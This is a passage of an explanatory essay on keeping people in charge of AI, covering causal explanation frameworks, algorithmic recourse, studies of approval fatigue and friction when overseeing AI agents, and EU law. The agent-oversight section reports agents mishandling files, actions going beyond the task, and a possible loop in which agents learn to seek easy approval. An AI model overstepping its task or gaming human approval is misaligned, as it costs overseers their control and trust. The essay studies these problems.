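Hattab's alternative, the Causal-Agency Framework, has three layers. The first, the causal and uncertainty engine, takes in raw data. For sepsis, these would include patients' temperatures, blood tests, treatments and outcomes. The engine uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable's value in terms of its causes. It also measures how much uncertainty comes from noisy data and how much from gaps in what the model has learned. It then outputs an estimate of what each possible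 action would do, along with these uncertainty scores.

The explanation and intervention module takes the engine's results and information from the interface about the user and what she asked. It turns these into statements a doctor can use, such as which cause she must act on to change the outcome, and turns the uncertainty scores into warnings, such as "Low confidence, input is novel".

The interface displays these statements and warnings. Hattab compares it to a cockpit rather than a dashboard, because the doctor can use it to override a decision, tell the system to ignore a reading, supply new data, or have the system start again from her own hypothesis. Her instructions go back to the explanation module, as do measurements of how well she and the system perform together.

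Hattab's diagram lacks a path from the other two layers back to the engine. If the doctor tells the system to ignore a faulty thermometer, the engine has to recalculate the patient's risk, or she changes the explanation but not the estimate.

### Seeing and doing

The engine is supposed to move from *P*(*Y* | *X*), the probability of *Y* among cases where *X* happens to be true, to *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)), the probability of *Y* if someone intervenes to make *X* true. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

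Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same illness, half of them mild cases and half severe. Among mild cases, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without it. Among severe cases, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without it. Doctors prioritize the patients who need treatment most, so 20% of mild patients and 80% of severe patients receive it.

| | Mild cases who recovered | Severe cases who recovered | All who recovered |
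|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 90 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 290 of 500 (58%) |
| Untreated | 320 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 350 of 500 (70%) |

The figures in the last column are *P*(recovery | treated) and *P*(recovery | untreated). A user who saw only these would conclude that the treatment lowers the chance of recovery by 12 percentage points, although it helps both mild and severe patients. The treated group does worse because 80% of its patients are severe cases, compared with 20% in the untreated group.

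To find out what the treatment does, we need to compare groups with the same mix of patients. If *Z* is severity, the adjustment formula is

*P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) × *P*(*Z*)

where Σ means adding up over the values of *Z*, here mild and severe. It weights each recovery rate by the share of all patients who are mild or severe, instead of the share within the treated or untreated group:

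*P*(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

*P*(recovery | do(not treat)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55

So the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 15 percentage points on average. Now, 640 of the 1,000 patients recover. A manager who believed the first pair of figures might stop the treatment and expect 700 recoveries, but would get 550. The first pair is still right for some predictions. If the manager knows only who has had the treatment and wants to predict how many of them will recover, the correct figure is 58%.

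This example supports Hattab's point about causes, but it also shows that LIME and SHAP are not always the source of the problem. If the hospital recorded severity and the model had learned the rates above, changing "untreated" to "treated" for a severe patient would raise the model's estimate from 30% to 50%, which is the true effect. If the hospital did not record severity, the same change would lower the estimate from 70% to 58%. The explanation would then describe the model accurately but mislead the doctor about her patient. A causal engine could not apply the formula either, because it would have no values for *Z*.

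### What the framework would need

Missing data is therefore a serious problem for the framework, as Hattab acknowledges. He says that finding hidden common causes often takes experiments or detailed background information that ordinary training data lack, and he warns that without valid data, even the best interface could show people "causal mirages". More data of the same sort would not help. Someone also has to know which variables to adjust for. If the hospital adjusted for patients' condition a day after treatment, it could hide some of the treatment's benefit. An engine that made such a mistake could be more dangerous than LIME, because it would present its answer as advice.

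Nobody has built or tested the framework as a whole. Hattab cites existing software that separates the two kinds of uncertainty in one family of models, but says that causal methods cannot yet do what the engine requires across different clinical settings. Doctors would also need training in causal inference to use the interface. Because the layers are separate, researchers could test parts of the design now, for example by checking whether a warning about unfamiliar data makes doctors more careful.

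It is unclear how the framework would apply to language models. *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026) points out that structural causal models need a specified set of variables and stable relationships between them. A sepsis model has something close to this, but a chatbot that summarises job applications does not. The recruiter could change a word in her request and see what happened to the summary, but she would learn only about the chatbot, much as she would with LIME, and not about what makes a good nurse.

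Uncertainty is also easy to lose when a language model acts in several steps. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a model that calls a software tool typically passes on only the tool's name and inputs. By the next step, a near tie between several actions looks the same as a confident choice. The paper proposes passing the uncertainty along with the choice, which is close to what Hattab wants and does not require a causal model.

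### Evidence without a recommendation

A less demanding way to leave the doctor in charge is to show her evidence for and against several diagnoses without recommending one. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this evaluative AI. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts it with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, in which a system gives an answer and then justifies it. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such systems on formal models of argument, partly so that people can contest them, but it presents a research agenda rather than a tested system.

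Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the idea on 290 people, who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked without AI. Others saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, with or without extra material, and one group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. People with evidence alone averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, versus 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

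The recommendations did change how much evidence people needed before they said yes. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

*c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

where *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes she accepts, and *Z* here converts a share into standard deviations. For example, someone who accepts 84% of real themes and 16% of false ones has a threshold of about 0. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 2% of false ones is about equally good at telling them apart, but has a threshold of about 1 because she needs more convincing.

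Compared with people who had no AI, the threshold was 0.19 lower for those who saw recommendations and 0.34 lower for those who also saw explanations. It was 0.09 lower for those who saw only evidence, which could easily be chance. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because tests that measure only accuracy would miss it. They found that people who knew more about the task were just as susceptible.

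It is less clear that the shift did harm. Participants were very reluctant to say yes at baseline, with a threshold of 1.16, and the recommendations made them somewhat less reluctant. A lower threshold is worrying if yes means accusing a suspect, but it might be welcome if yes means sending a patient for another scan. The better objection is that participants did not choose to lower their standards and may not have known that they had. The case for evidence alone is also weaker than it looks, because drops of 0.09 and 0.19 are not very different.

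Trauma doctors seem to have gained more from recommendations. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of badly injured children and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. With a display that only organised the patient's information, the odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times those without AI (plausible range 0.79 to 1.98), which was not a significant improvement. When the display also gave recommendations, a quarter of them deliberately wrong, the odds were 1.80 times those without AI (1.21 to 2.70). The two displays did not differ significantly.

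The recommendations may not explain much of this gain. They appeared only at the end of each case, and in about a third of the decisions the clinician answered and moved on before seeing one. In the other 274, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a correct recommendation 15 times and from a right answer to a wrong recommendation twice. Even the answers that clinicians settled on before the end were more accurate with the display that would later give a recommendation (64% against 55%), although the two displays worked the same way until then. Some of the difference may therefore be due to chance.

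Neither experiment shows that evidence alone leads to better decisions than recommendations do, but it may help people learn. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which people making decisions about nutrition learned more when an AI gave them explanations without recommendations. That would matter to a hospital that wanted its junior doctors to be able to work without the AI later.

### Telling people what they could change

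The people a system judges usually have no interface to it. Algorithmic recourse is meant to help by telling them what they could change to get a different decision. The usual method is a counterfactual explanation, which finds the smallest change to someone's details that would make the model accept them. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have given her the loan if she had earned $4,000 more. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that this tells people what result they need but not how to achieve it. They propose recommending actions instead, using a causal model to work out their effects.

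Causes matter because a change can satisfy the model without making the person better qualified. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company whose model has learned that good software engineers tend to have a master's degree or to be active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A rejected applicant who takes a degree will learn something, but one who is told to be more active on GitHub can install a tool that posts for her every day. If enough people do this, activity on the site will no longer indicate skill, the company's next model will ignore it, and everyone who followed the advice may be rejected again.

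König and colleagues simulated this with data on college admissions. After they retrained the model on data that included people who had followed counterfactual advice, the acceptance rate among those people fell by nearly 80%. It did not fall when they limited the advice to actions that would improve students' actual grades. In their simulation, changes that wouldn't improve grades were easier to make than ones that would, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often. Giving the better advice also requires knowing what causes what, and they say this knowledge is rarely complete.

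*RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou et al., 2026) compared 27 recourse methods and found no overall winner. In a test of seven methods, the share of advice for a neural network that still worked under a later model ranged from 34% to 100%. The method that scored 100% found no working advice for a neural network that predicted reoffending. For that task, some methods changed all seven features in the data while others changed one. The benchmark also treats criminal history as something people can change, although they cannot undo past offences.

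The smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for a particular person. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 20 people chose between pairs of suggestions for a rejected loan application. They preferred the suggestion that the standard measure rated as closer to the original application about 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then worked out how hard each of 41 other people found different changes. These participants chose suggestions fitted to their own answers 80.2% of the time. They also had limits, and one would not consider any suggestion that took his credit score above 780 because it would require years of on-time payments. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) presents a method for building such personal limits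 into causal recourse.

However, no system will know everything that matters to an applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three experiments, each with about 100 people acting as career counsellors. A model had rejected a student for an internship, and participants chose courses for the student to take before reapplying. The student needed to succeed quickly, but neither the model nor the explanations took account of when the courses ran. The researchers compared three kinds of explanation with reason codes, a ranked list of the skills that mattered most.

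| Explanation | Success, compared with reason codes | Semesters needed when the timetable clashed, compared with reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% vs 77.2% | 2.90 vs 2.47 |
| Bars like those of LIME and SHAP | 81.0% vs 79.2% | 2.62 vs 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% vs 72.3% | 2.95 vs 2.36 |

Most people given a counterfactual followed it closely, even when this delayed the student by a semester. Those given reason codes more often worked out a plan that fitted the timetable, and they were no less likely to succeed than people given one counterfactual. Two counterfactuals led to more successful applications, and also to quicker ones when one of the two fitted the timetable. When neither fitted, people took longer than those given reason codes.

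About three-quarters of participants nevertheless preferred the single counterfactual to reason codes, mainly because it was more specific. This supports Hattab's view that satisfaction is a poor test of an explanation. The findings fit less well with his emphasis on causal advice, since the plainest explanation gave people the most freedom to use what they knew. But the model used only four skills, and a ranked list might be much less useful to someone whose loan depended on fifty factors.

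### Contesting a decision

Recourse also assumes that the decision was right and the applicant has to change. Someone who thinks a decision was wrong needs a way to contest it. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision could be wrong. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. It might reject a woman who would have repaid. Or its model might estimate her chance at 75% when people with her details actually have an 85% chance. The bank would then have broken its own rule, whether or not she would have repaid.

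LIME and counterfactual explanations give a rejected loan applicant weak grounds for challenging the decision. If the bank says it would have accepted her with $200 more income, she could reply that $200 cannot turn a bad risk into a good one. Even if she is right, the bank may have been wrong to reject her, or it may be wrong to accept people who earn $200 more. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such explanations can show at most that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case. There may be no mistake at all, because any cut-off will separate some people who are almost identical.

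They propose three kinds of evidence that should get a decision reversed. An applicant for a nursing job might show that the employer's filter misread the date on her licence and would have accepted her with the right one. She might show that the filter left out a relevant qualification that would have changed the result. Or she might show that the employer could have chosen another, equally accurate filter that would have accepted her, so her rejection depended on an arbitrary choice.

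The last kind is the hardest to act on. If ten equally good filters would each choose different people for ten interviews, many rejected applicants could make the same complaint, and the employer could not interview them all. The proposal also holds employers only to their own standards, so it does not help an applicant who thinks it unfair to penalise gaps in employment at all, which may be her real objection.

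Freiesleben and colleagues' argument is theoretical. They did not test whether people could use such evidence or employers would accept it. Much of this evidence would also have to come from the employer. At Tyler, the operator and the physicist could reproduce the fault because they had access to the machine. A rejected applicant cannot run the filter again with the right date, let alone train another one to compare it with. Unless the employer chooses or is legally required to give her this information, she may never learn that she had a case.

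## Keeping people in charge of AI agents

Researchers have mostly tested explanations and controls for single decisions, such as a loan or a diagnosis. But an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing what to do next and using other software to do it. A recruiter might tell an agent to fill a nursing post, and it would write the advertisement, search for candidates, compare them, email the best ones and book interviews. She would only approve some of these steps when the agent asked.

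She would then be judging actions before she could see their results, and a harmful result can come from steps that each look harmless. Suppose the agent asks to save its notes on the applicants in a shared folder, and she agrees. Later it asks to send the interviewers a link to the folder, and she agrees again. If the notes include an applicant's illness, she has disclosed it to all the interviewers, although neither request was about health. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information someone needs to judge an action may lie outside it.

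Some requests are also hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not give them enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the file.

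### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities people need to do it well. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiments. They think agents make so many requests that people stop reading them properly, then lose track of what the agent is doing and, over time, lose their skill at the work through lack of practice. Careless approvals may also train the agent to seek easy approval.

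Mitchell and colleagues trace the problem to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and the less she knows about what is going on. She is therefore least prepared to take over in the rare, difficult cases where she is needed most. With agents, the operator is usually also the user. A recruiter, for example, who uses an agent to fill a post is also supposed to check that it does so safely, but every careful check delays the hire she wants.

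There is direct evidence of approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of its requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This proves little by itself, since most of the requests are probably safe. But in an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

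The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may explain some of their carelessness. Anthropic also does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the people who had got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automated check, so it had a reason to make manual review look bad.

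Fatigue may not be the only reason people approve agents' requests without reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests, but also skipping review when they were short of time. A programmer with a deadline may knowingly approve requests she hasn't read.

The evidence that overseers lose awareness of the situation is less direct. Research on older automation found that people who only monitor a system respond more slowly and make more mistakes when they have to take over. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on programmers' own accounts, including research in which they felt distant from the code they had to review. It is reasonable to expect the same problem with agents, but these accounts do not measure it.

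The claim about fading skill is weaker still. The colonoscopy studies from Poland and Norway reached different conclusions about whether doctors lose skill, and none of those doctors was overseeing an agent. In a theoretical paper, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept that people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but worry that an emergency may not leave enough time. This matters more for a pilot than for a recruiter, who could spend a week reading applications again.

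If developers treat approvals as a sign that an agent has done well, and tired users approve anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could make agents produce more of it. Mitchell and colleagues call this feedback loop "potential", and nobody has shown that it has happened to agents. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not strongly favour disempowering replies from a chatbot, so the loop may not be inevitable, though approvals of an agent's actions could work differently.

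Mitchell and colleagues sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence that oversight reduces attention during a working day is much stronger than the evidence that it erodes skill over several years.

### Ways to keep reviewers thinking

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to protect people's ability to oversee agents. Some of their remedies use friction, a deliberate step that makes someone think before going on. The recruiter could read a sample of applications and record whom she would interview before the agent showed her its choices. This would keep the agent's choices from influencing hers and allow the two to be compared later. The software could also hide its answer until she asked for it, so that she could handle some vacancies alone. Before an important step, it could ask her what evidence would change her mind.

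Other remedies would save her attention for decisions that need it. Her employer could let the agent search and draft freely, but require her approval before it contacted an applicant. She could also review the agent's work in batches. If she saw forty draft rejections together, she might notice that most were to people returning from a career break, which she could easily miss when approving them one at a time. But a batch helps only if she looks through it, because she could also approve forty mistakes with one click.

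People seem to pay more attention to some larger decisions. Users of Anthropic's programming agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that users are directing the work, but they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the figure isn't evidence that they would notice a danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes options beyond approving or rejecting, such as letting people change a proposed action or redirect the agent partway through a task.

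When an agent must ask before acting, the protection depends on how users respond. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), permission rules that users wrote in advance blocked fewer actions that went beyond the task than case-by-case approval did. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead under the rules, users had approved 133 when the agent asked. An outright ban works even when nobody is paying attention, whereas requiring the agent to ask only postpones the user's decision.

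Employers would have to make the remaining changes. They could have recruiters fill some vacancies without AI to maintain their skills. They could also enforce breaks, move people between assisted and unassisted work, and split the oversight of long tasks into shifts. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to replace targets that reward volume with rewards for careful review, and to avoid having work approved by anyone who benefits from its approval. Breaks and rotation have an advantage over friction because they do not depend on people noticing their own fatigue.

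An employer could also plant known mistakes in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, much as airports test baggage screeners. A reviewer who missed several might need a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results in performance reviews. Mitchell and colleagues gathered these remedies from several fields and have not tested them together.

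### Tests of friction

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known experiment on friction in AI advice, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and picked a similar-tasting replacement with fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right about the first choice 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice before seeing them. The table shows how people did on the first choice when the AI was wrong.

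| Group | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| AI suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| AI suggestion with friction | 27% | 48% |

Friction therefore undid a little under half of the harm from bad advice. It did not significantly reduce how often people copied the AI's mistake in full, including its replacement ingredient (26% with friction, 30% without). It also did not improve overall accuracy, which also counts the questions the AI got right.

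People rated the system as more complex with friction (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Friction did not significantly reduce how much people liked the system overall, but it did for those who most enjoyed effortful thinking. These people also benefited most. When the AI was wrong, friction helped both them and the other participants find the right ingredient, but only they also got significantly better at the whole task. A company that used friction might therefore give the most help to people who were already inclined to check the AI.

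More recent trials have had mixed results. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, asked students at an American university to write a proposal for a data analysis. Each student then received eight suggestions from an AI, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended an invented theory with fictitious references. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to give a written reason.

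Among the 129 students in these two groups, having to give a reason cut acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. It did not reduce acceptance of sound suggestions, which was 81% without reasons and 86% with them. Students became more selective instead of rejecting everything, as a designer would hope. But many of the reasons were as short as "worth adding", and some students repeated the same phrase for every flawed suggestion.

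A third group could accept all eight suggestions with a single choice, as many commercial tools allow, and 32% did. Among students who decided on each suggestion separately without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight. Asking people for more decisions does not necessarily make them think harder, so agents that request approval at every step may not get more careful review.

Friction can also add more time than the AI saves. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six versions that added friction, and without AI. People took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot, and more than three minutes longer with a version that required long prompts and gave short replies. On average, all six versions took longer than writing without AI.

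All six also increased frustration and made people feel more strongly that the writing was theirs. When people had to draft their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, frustration rose less than a third as much as with the long-prompt version. Some people evaded the friction, and one padded prompts with strings of repeated letters. The experiment did not test whether friction helped people catch mistakes.

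*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to an agent's work. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a mistake. Before judging the draft, people either answered questions about what the plan assumed, considered what would happen if an important step changed, did both, or did neither.

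Participants who examined assumptions missed the fewest mistakes, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend this kind of question. They missed significantly fewer than people who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than people who answered no questions. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, examining assumptions was associated with lower odds of judging the AI's work correctly. Participants thought doing both exercises was the most helpful, but those who did both were not significantly more accurate than those who did neither. The trial gives little reason to think that questions about a plan will help someone oversee an agent.

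Friction may fail in professional work too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of friction did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. Together, the trials suggest that giving a reason for each decision can help when mistakes are common and people know enough to spot them. They do not show that friction would keep someone alert through a day of overseeing an agent that is nearly always right.

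### Whether the problem will solve itself

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Margondai and colleagues address an older version of the objection. Plato has Socrates warn that writing would make people forgetful, and similar fears about printing and calculators proved exaggerated. They answer that AI can replace judgement itself, that companies profit when people use it more, and that many systems adapt to their users.

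These reasons suggest that adapting might be hard, but they do not show that people will fail to do it. Anthropic's figures are more worrying. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of one version of its programming agent had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off. People have adapted to the interruptions by removing them, which does not help them recognise a dangerous command.

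Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who say that better tools will solve the problem, since some of their own remedies are tools. But they argue that explanations help only people who are attentive, and that no interface can make up for an exhausting workload. They are right about explanations. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without the AI.

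Mitchell and colleagues give too little weight to automated checks, which they treat mainly as a supplement to human review. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. Adding their review to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Asking people to approve every command is hard to defend when they catch so few of the dangerous ones, though they might do better if they had to review only a few doubtful cases.

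People are still needed alongside an automated check, though. The check can stop an agent from deleting a database, but the recruiter still has to decide what she should want in a nurse. The check may even give her more time to think about that. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Bainbridge's irony applies again here, because someone who has stopped reviewing routine actions will have had little practice when an important one comes along.

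The most ambitious objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are reliably aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no one has demonstrated such systems and that current laws require oversight anyway. They add that training on human preferences cannot solve the problem if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less careful. These are good reasons to oversee today's agents, but they do not show that oversight will always be necessary.

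Two parts of the reply are weaker. Mitchell and colleagues say that perfect agents would not be desirable, since people learn from failures, but this does not help a patient whose medical records an agent has published. They also point out that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which they take as a sign that human feedback will not reliably correct the models. But this trend weakens their argument about the feedback loop, because tired people's approvals matter less if developers train on them less.

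### Who pays for careful review

The experiment by Tao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how long careful review takes. Students who didn't accept everything typically took about two minutes to decide on their eight suggestions, or five if they had to give reasons. Requiring reasons led students to reject about one more flawed suggestion each on average, so avoiding each mistake took about three extra minutes. If only one suggestion in twenty had been flawed and students had behaved in the same way, avoiding each mistake would have taken about half an hour. Spending that long is reasonable to prevent a wrong drug dose but excessive for a clumsy sentence.

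The person who spends this time is often not the one who benefits. Suppose an agent sends the recruiter 200 requests a day. She can click through them in ten minutes if she spends three seconds on each, but reading each for thirty seconds would take an hour and forty minutes. If her targets allow only ten minutes, careful review will make her look slower than a colleague who approves everything. Applicants would benefit from her care, but they will never know. If she hurries and something goes wrong, her employer can point out that she approved it.

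Mitchell and colleagues say that oversight should be a joint effort but now falls almost entirely on users. Breaks, rotation and practice without AI would shift more of the burden to employers, who would pay for hours in which the agent could have done the work faster. This seems fair, since employers gain most from the agent's speed. But an employer has little financial reason to pay for careful review if most of the harm from careless approvals falls on applicants.

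## Laws that protect human agency

The market does not give employers a reason to pay for careful review, but legislators can. They can require companies to keep a person in charge, forbid them to manipulate people, or let people challenge decisions. The EU has done all three, though it has postponed some of the most important duties.

### Duties of oversight

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets stricter requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies that develop high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, stop it safely, and "disregard, override or reverse" what it recommends.

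The article mentions automation bias but only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment suggests that awareness may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these barely address whether an overseer could realistically meet the requirements at each decision.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting CVs, marking exams and scoring people's credit among high-risk uses, so the recruiter's filter would count. A chatbot or a social media feed does not count merely because it influences what people do. Article 26 also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The recruiter's employer would therefore have to let her overrule the filter, but neither article specifies how much time she must have to do it.

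None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one of the standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed those demands.

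An exemption in the same law may matter more than the delay. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the maker can keep selling copies of the same model. A company that launched a hiring filter in November 2027 could sell it to private employers for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

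A weaker duty, on staff AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 to companies that develop or use AI. These companies originally had to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now only have to support its development. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Bans on manipulation

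Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, forbids AI that uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It also bans AI that exploits someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The aim is to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

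The threshold is high because all the conditions must be met, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices*. The system must use one of these techniques, the technique must materially distort what someone does, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely man that it will suffer if he logs off, and he spends his savings to keep it running. That could meet every condition. A chatbot that agrees with a woman's complaints until she leaves her partner is a harder case, because agreeing is not obviously a deceptive technique and it would be hard to show that she is worse off. The slow change in people's aims that worried Mitelut and colleagues would be harder still to prove. In May 2026, the Commission concluded that it was too early to assess how the bans were working.

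The Digital Services Act sets a lower threshold because it doesn't require proof of significant harm. Since February 2024, Article 25 has banned online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified account.

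But Article 25 covers only platforms that publish their users' content, which include TikTok but not Netflix. It also doesn't apply where consumer or data protection law already covers a practice. When the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's autoplay and endless scrolling in February 2026, it relied on the platform's separate duty to assess and reduce risks. The Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive and deceptive design more broadly, and its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would become law only after the Parliament and the member states agree on a text, which usually takes years.

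### Rights to a person and to an explanation

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are needed for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

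The word "solely" leaves a loophole. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that a company can avoid these protections just by setting up a human review department. Courts have made this harder. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber over drivers whose accounts it had deactivated, because human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic.

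Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise, the person could have been left without legal protection, since the bank did not know how the score was calculated and the agency had not refused the loan.

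In 2025, the same court ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet, in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data, and that a formula was not enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this kind of explanation, known as a counterfactual explanation, weak grounds for challenging a decision. She could therefore receive everything the court described and still not know whether the company had made a mistake.

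Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also covers decisions that are not solely automated, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, AlgoSoc contrasted the Act's explicit right with the GDPR's ambiguous one and doubted how much the new right would add if the GDPR already contained one. The ruling has strengthened that doubt for fully automated decisions.

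BEUC, Europe's main consumer group, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 does not itself entitle anyone to a new decision.

The right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a company could argue that the right covers nothing until December 2027.

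### Outside the EU

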